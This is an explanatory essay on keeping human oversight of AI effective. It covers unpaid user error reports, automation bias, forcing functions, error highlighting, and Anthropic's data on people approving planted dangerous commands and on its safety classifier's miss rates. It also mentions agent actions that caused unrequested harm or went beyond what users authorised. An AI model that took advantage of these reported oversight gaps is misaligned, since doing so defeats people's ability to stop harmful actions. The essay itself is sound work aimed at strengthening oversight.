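A company that depends on users' reports gets part of its quality control for free. Zhang and colleagues warn that flagging can become a way to extract unpaid labour, especially from marginalised people, who face more abuse and so have more to report. Their interviewees saw flagging as a right and often as a duty, but one pointed out that it is the platform's duty to act on a flag.

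Rare errors make the burden more unequal. For a developer to have a 90% chance of receiving at least one report of an error that affects 5,000 people, each of them needs only a 0.046% chance of reporting it. If the error affects 50 people who speak the same dialect, each needs a 4.5% chance, about a hundred times as high. The smaller group has to be far more diligent to get the same attention, and its members may already have more errors to deal with.

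Asking for more useful reports gives users more work. In the bachelor's thesis *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, Turgut (2025) argues that a flag is not enough when a model misrepresents a group, because the developers don't know what an accurate answer would look like. Turgut's interface therefore has users select the faulty passage and answer a series of questions, then lets them rewrite the passage or supply a better source. Eight people with ADHD tried it, and Turgut reports that their feedback was more concrete and precise than with a basic form. But the interface also asks people whom the model has misrepresented to do the developer's research.

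The usual reply is that some failures would stay hidden without users. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that expert auditors may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm or fail to anticipate the situation in which it arises. The Pakistani student's report is a good example. Sharma and colleagues argue that AI-generated feedback can't fully capture context and cultural differences, so it is unlikely to replace users' reports.

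This is a strong argument for listening to users, but it doesn't justify leaving them unpaid. The Pakistani student's knowledge would have been just as useful if a company had hired him to test the system. Deng and colleagues call for companies to pay people who audit their products, although they found it hard to say how. Paying per report would leave users unpaid for prompts that led nowhere, and some students who wrote few reports for the number of prompts they tried still wrote ones that the professionals singled out. Paying by the hour could reward people who only pretend to test the system. One practitioner suggested bonuses for exploring neglected topics, which would at least direct money to the topics with few volunteers.

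Payment wouldn't give users any say in what the company does with their findings. Several of the practitioners said they would prioritise reports that surprised other users, and one explained that such a case might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues worry that choosing reports this way serves the company's reputation more than the people affected. They want users to be able to organise independently of companies, and they want legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems.

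A developer can't pay everyone who flags an error, and most people wouldn't expect payment for a ten-second report. The developer could keep the first report short and voluntary, then offer to pay users whose cases need a longer explanation. A traveller given the wrong date would only have to flag it. Someone whose dialect or disability the system keeps getting wrong could flag the error just as quickly, then decide later whether to spend a paid hour helping the developer understand why it happens.

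## Can checking be made easier without weakening oversight?

Designers can make checking easier without weakening oversight if they help people see whether an output is right, not just approve it faster. In one set of experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when verifying an explanation was much faster than doing the task. But in a test by Anthropic, people who had to approve each command before an AI agent ran it stopped only 14% of the dangerous ones.

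Designers have good reason to reduce the effort of checking, because effort puts people off. But approving is nearly always easier to speed up than checking. A traveller who can book a whole trip with one click saves time whether or not she has read the dates, and after a few good trips she may stop reading them. High stakes don't reliably prevent this. Shao and colleagues found that users critiqued Claude's output more often in moderately important work than in work where an error could do the most damage.

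### Why do people accept wrong suggestions?

Some overreliance is simple inattention, but automation bias means following a machine's suggestion against other evidence. The traveller shows automation bias if she sees in the programme that the conference starts on 14 May and still books the flight for the 15th because the assistant chose it. Showing her better evidence may not help if she trusts the assistant more.

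But people may also accept a wrong answer because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer.

A simple version of this argument is that a check is worth making when

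*v* < *q* × *L*,

where *v* is the time the check takes, *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, and *L* is the time a wrong answer would cost. Suppose one answer in five is wrong and each wrong answer costs the user ten minutes. A check that always finds the error is then worth up to two minutes. If redoing the task takes five minutes and following the AI's explanation takes four, she will do neither. If the explanation takes 30 seconds, she should read it.

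As AI systems improve, each check is worth less of a user's time. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, the same check is worth just six seconds, so sensible people will skip it unless it becomes much quicker. They will also check too little when somebody else would suffer from the error, because their own *L* is then smaller than the actual loss.

### Explanations that are quick to verify

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall.

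The drawn path made no clear difference in the small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes. In the largest (50 by 50), it reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. This fits the argument, because solving a large maze takes far longer than following a line through it.

When the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation. The words contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace them through the maze square by square. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

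In the most helpful version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted any of the AI's wrong suggestions. With so few participants, the share of people who sometimes miss a marked error could still be nearly one in five, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can plainly see its mistake.

The mazes were a favourable case, though, because the explanation always exposed the error. An assistant that has misread the date of a conference might explain that it chose a flight on 15 May so that the traveller would arrive in time. This explanation is easy to read and fits the plan, but it is based on the same mistake. The traveller needs to see the conference date the assistant used, which she can compare with the one she knows.

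Some research supports showing an AI's assumptions in this way. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which breaking a data-analysis task into editable steps and assumptions made it easier for users to verify and steer the output. It also cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions. Hiding part of the reasoning to make people think may therefore remove what they need to find errors.

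By the same argument, a source beside a claim should help only if it makes the check much shorter. If the source is a link to a 40-page conference brochure, the traveller still has to search for the date. A quoted line beside the flight, such as "Opening session: 14 May, 9:00", lets her compare the dates in a few seconds. But a source can't show her what the assistant left out, and an impressive list of links may reassure people who never open them.

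Marking what has changed in a revised plan, much as RecalibrateGPT's Delta button does, should help for the same reason. But the traveller could still miss a hotel booking that should have changed and didn't, because it wouldn't be marked. A better display would also list the bookings that depend on the flight, including those the assistant did not change.

### Do marks on likely errors help?

A spelling checker underlines doubtful words to show the writer where to look. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested similar highlighting in AI-generated code. Thirty programmers each fixed three faulty programs, spending up to ten minutes on each.

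The researchers compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. The first highlighted tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model generates, if the model had assigned them a low probability. The second highlighted code that other programmers were likely to change. To identify that code, the researchers had six programmers fix each program beforehand and marked whatever at least four of them had edited.

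| What the tool highlighted | Average time | Average share of tests passed | Programmers who reached the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3 minutes | 38% | 70% |
| Tokens the model considered unlikely | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 70% |
| Code that other programmers had changed | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 44% |

Programmers were clearly faster with the second kind of highlighting than with the first. Its speed advantage over no highlighting was only marginally significant, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

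The model's probabilities were a poor guide to errors because a model can be uncertain without being wrong. When it names a variable, for example, many names would work, so each gets a low probability. A model can also be confident about something false. One participant saw so many highlights based on these probabilities that they became noise, and the participant "completely ignored" them.

The better highlights came from people who had already fixed the same three programs, so the result was close to a best case. A real tool would have to predict errors in code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of programmers' edits, a sensible use of implicit feedback. But those records contain only the errors that programmers noticed, so the tool might miss the errors that are hardest to notice.

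Highlighting could weaken oversight, because people may treat unmarked text as safe. One program added an unwanted zero to every answer. The tool highlighted the zero, and deleting it was enough to pass the tests, but the program would still fail in an unusual case they didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with the better highlights made this mistake, compared with two of the eleven without highlights. Those three took 6.8 minutes on average, and the two without highlights took 7.5. These numbers are far too small to show that the highlights caused the mistake, but a larger study should look for errors both inside and outside the marked passages.

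Marks would help the traveller most on items the assistant had guessed or couldn't confirm, such as an arrival date she never gave it. They would need to be rare, because if half the plan were marked, she would be back to checking everything.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can make AI suggestions harder to accept instead of making them easier to check. One way is to add a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and pushes people to think, such as making them answer before they see the AI's suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

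*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) is the best-known test with AI. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the ingredients and suggested replacements, but it overlooked the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The analysis covered 199 people.

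Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click to see the suggestion, choose their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
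| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. A short pause evidently undoes only part of the harm from a wrong suggestion.

Forcing also made no significant difference across all the meals, probably because it led people to reject some good suggestions too. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

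If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same gains and losses would leave people with about four fewer correct answers in 100. That could still be a good trade if the prevented errors were dangerous and the extra mistakes trivial, but it would be a bad one for a low-stakes task such as choosing a restaurant.

Users disliked the forcing designs, but less than the designs' reputation suggests. People rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but overall were not significantly less willing to use them often. The dislike was significant only among people who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. Forcing also significantly reduced overreliance only in that group, from 77% to 57%, so the people who benefited most seem to have disliked it most.

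When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. A company that chose a design by user preference could easily pick the one that let the most errors through, much as rewarding a model for good ratings can make it sycophantic.

### Forcing questions about an AI's plan

Newer research has tried cognitive forcing with language models, whose answers are longer and harder to judge than a single suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors.

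Before the final review, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second group considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group that answered them accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only compared with the group that got what-if questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, which is the comparison a designer most needs. The what-if questions may simply have distracted people, although participants considered them more helpful.

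A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who answered the assumption questions as for people who had no questions (an odds ratio of 0.45). If 60% of feedback were accurate without the questions, about 40% would be accurate with them.

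However, this analysis ranks the four groups in the opposite order from the raw results. It also finds that feedback was more accurate on the faulty drafts, whereas the raw results show it was less accurate. A plausible explanation is that the analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, the analysis would be evidence for the assumption questions. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the discrepancy, the experiment is weak support for either view.

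Forcing has also failed outright in a study cited by *AI Watchdog*, where three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. Perhaps participants knew too little to improve on the AI's recommendations however long they thought. A pause gives people time to use what they know, so it can't do much for a traveller who doesn't know when the conference opens.

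This makes forcing better suited to a few important decisions than to every answer. Before paying for the trip, the assistant could ask the traveller to enter the date by which she must arrive, without showing her the flight date. Software can then flag any conflict between the two. Typing one date takes a few seconds, and she can't complete the step just by clicking.

### When is lower trust a gain?

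Correcting an AI system may itself make people more wary of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put errors in 18 of the pictures.

About half the participants corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, while the others only marked each picture as right or wrong. The researchers told the first group that the system would learn from their corrections, and added a 45-second wait between rounds to make this believable. In each group, the system improved over three rounds for some people, got worse for others, and stayed the same for the rest.

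Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation between people. The researchers had expected corrections to raise trust when the system improved.

Both groups had to look for errors, so noticing them can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that errors are easier to remember than the pictures the system got right because fixing them takes time and effort. People may also have been annoyed at having to fix them.

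Whether the lower trust was good depends on what people would otherwise have believed. The system was right in 80% of pictures. If making corrections lowered a user's estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 80%, she now has a better idea of when to check. If it lowered her estimate from 80% to 70%, she may check unnecessarily or stop using a system that helps her. Honeycutt and colleagues cite train operators who disabled alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased.

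Even well-founded doubt helps oversight only if it leads people to check the right things. Someone who trusts an assistant less might check every date more carefully, or might check nothing and feel vaguely uneasy. Trust is more useful when it varies with the task. The traveller could rely on the assistant for restaurant descriptions and still check every date. A design that records her corrections could remind her which kinds of information to check.

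The experiment also made corrections compulsory and fairly laborious. In the meal study described earlier, people trusted records more when they had corrected them by telling the AI what to change than when they had edited them by hand. An easier correction may leave a weaker memory of the error. That would be pleasant for the user but could remove a useful warning that the system makes mistakes.

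### Agents that ask before they act

Checking becomes more urgent when an AI agent can act without the user first copying its answer somewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can change files and run commands on a user's computer. In its original mode it asks for permission first, so a long task can produce dozens of requests.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and about half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval.

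A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

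Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or growing trust could explain this, but people who received many requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

Anthropic ran the same commands past a classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action is safe enough to run, and it blocked 89% of them. In the company's "auto mode", this classifier blocks risky actions and lets the rest run. When it blocks an action, Claude either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

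The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Using human approval alongside the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but users would have had to answer every prompt.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the comparison may make the classifier look better than it is. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so a bad command would have done them little harm. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands, while the hard cases in practice are often commands that are fine in one project and disastrous in another. A developer who knows which database holds the real customer records might catch some that the classifier misses.

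Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage with serious harm will be lower there even if auto mode prevents none. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

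People seem to look harder at some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may often just prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Still, unlike a request to run one of 80 commands, a plan arrives once, when the user is thinking about the task, and describes it in terms she cares about.

Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News, but experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

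Experienced users may be replacing approvals with closer attention to what the agent is doing. But they probably also give the agent longer tasks, with more actions per turn. If a new user's turn had 5 actions and an experienced user's had 20, the new user would interrupt once every 100 actions and the experienced user about once every 220. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can stop an action by refusing permission.

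### Would it help to show people fewer requests?

If people approve most requests without reading them, showing them only the requests that matter can help, but only if the software chooses the right ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tired reviewer of 100 requests catches 30% of the harmful ones. A reviewer who sees only 10 selected requests has more time for each and catches 70% of the harmful ones among them. The other 90 requests go ahead without review. If the software passes on a share *s* of all harmful requests, the second reviewer catches 0.70 × *s* of them, so selection is better only when

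*s* > 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%.

| Share of harmful requests passed on | Share of all harmful requests caught | Compared with reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (choosing at random) | 7% | Much worse |
| 43% | 30% | The same |
| 60% | 42% | Better |
| 90% | 63% | More than twice as good |

The worse people are at reviewing everything, the fewer harmful requests the software has to pass on to them to improve the overall catch rate. If people reviewing everything catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, selection does better once the software passes on more than 19% of the harmful requests. This assumes that people would still catch 70% of the ones they see, which nobody has shown for these testers.

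That 70% is probably the weakest number in the calculation. If one request in 100 is harmful and the software usually includes it in the ten it selects, about nine of the ten are false alarms. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, about 99 in 100 of the selected requests are harmless, and people may soon click through them as they did before, even though they have fewer to check.

Blocking the selected actions automatically avoids this problem. If a classifier flags 89% of dangerous commands and a person then catches 70% of those, together they stop 62%, whereas automatic blocking would stop all 89%. But automatic blocking also stops some harmless actions, and someone has to be able to release them. A reasonable division is to block actions that would be disastrous if wrong, ask about those where the user has information the software lacks, and let people undo the rest.

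Users can check an action afterwards instead of beforehand if they can undo it. If the assistant reserves a flight that the traveller can cancel for free within 24 hours, she can review it that evening instead of approving it in a hurry. She can't undo a non-refundable ticket purchase or an email to her boss, so it makes more sense for the assistant to interrupt her before taking those actions.

### How to test whether a design preserves oversight

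The most important measure is the share of errors that people catch, which developers can estimate by planting known errors. They should compare the new design with the old one and, where possible, with people working without AI. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs looked good compared with an ordinary AI suggestion, but much less so compared with no suggestion.

Tests that compare how many errors users catch with different designs need to be fairly large. If each person sees one planted error, distinguishing a 70% catch rate from a 60% one takes about 350 people per design. An experiment with 30 people can detect a large difference in speed and still miss a loss of accuracy that would matter to a hospital or a bank.

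A test should count false alarms as well as caught errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Even with so few false alarms, if one action in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would block about eight of every 10,000 actions correctly and about 40 by mistake. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

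Planted errors should come at random points in a session of realistic length. A ten-minute trial would have shown Anthropic's testers at about 17% and missed the fall to 5%. Some errors should also appear where the design gives no warning, because a tool that marks likely errors could improve detection in the passages it marks and reduce it elsewhere.

Finally, developers should test whether users can still stop the system in time. If an agent deletes the wrong files at ten per second and the user takes 20 seconds to notice and press stop, 200 files are gone even though the stop button worked. Testers could start a wrong but harmless action during a long task, then measure how long people take to stop it and how much they can restore.

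This should include the moments when the software returns control to the user. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking for permission after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour, and she has to judge requests from a task she hasn't followed. A short account of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier blocked it would probably help her more than the next command alone.

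Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires some of these abilities in high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and halt the system safely. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

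A warning about automation bias and a stop button would be easy to add before then, but neither would show that anyone catches the errors. Anthropic's testers had a button to refuse the dangerous command, and 86% of them still approved it.
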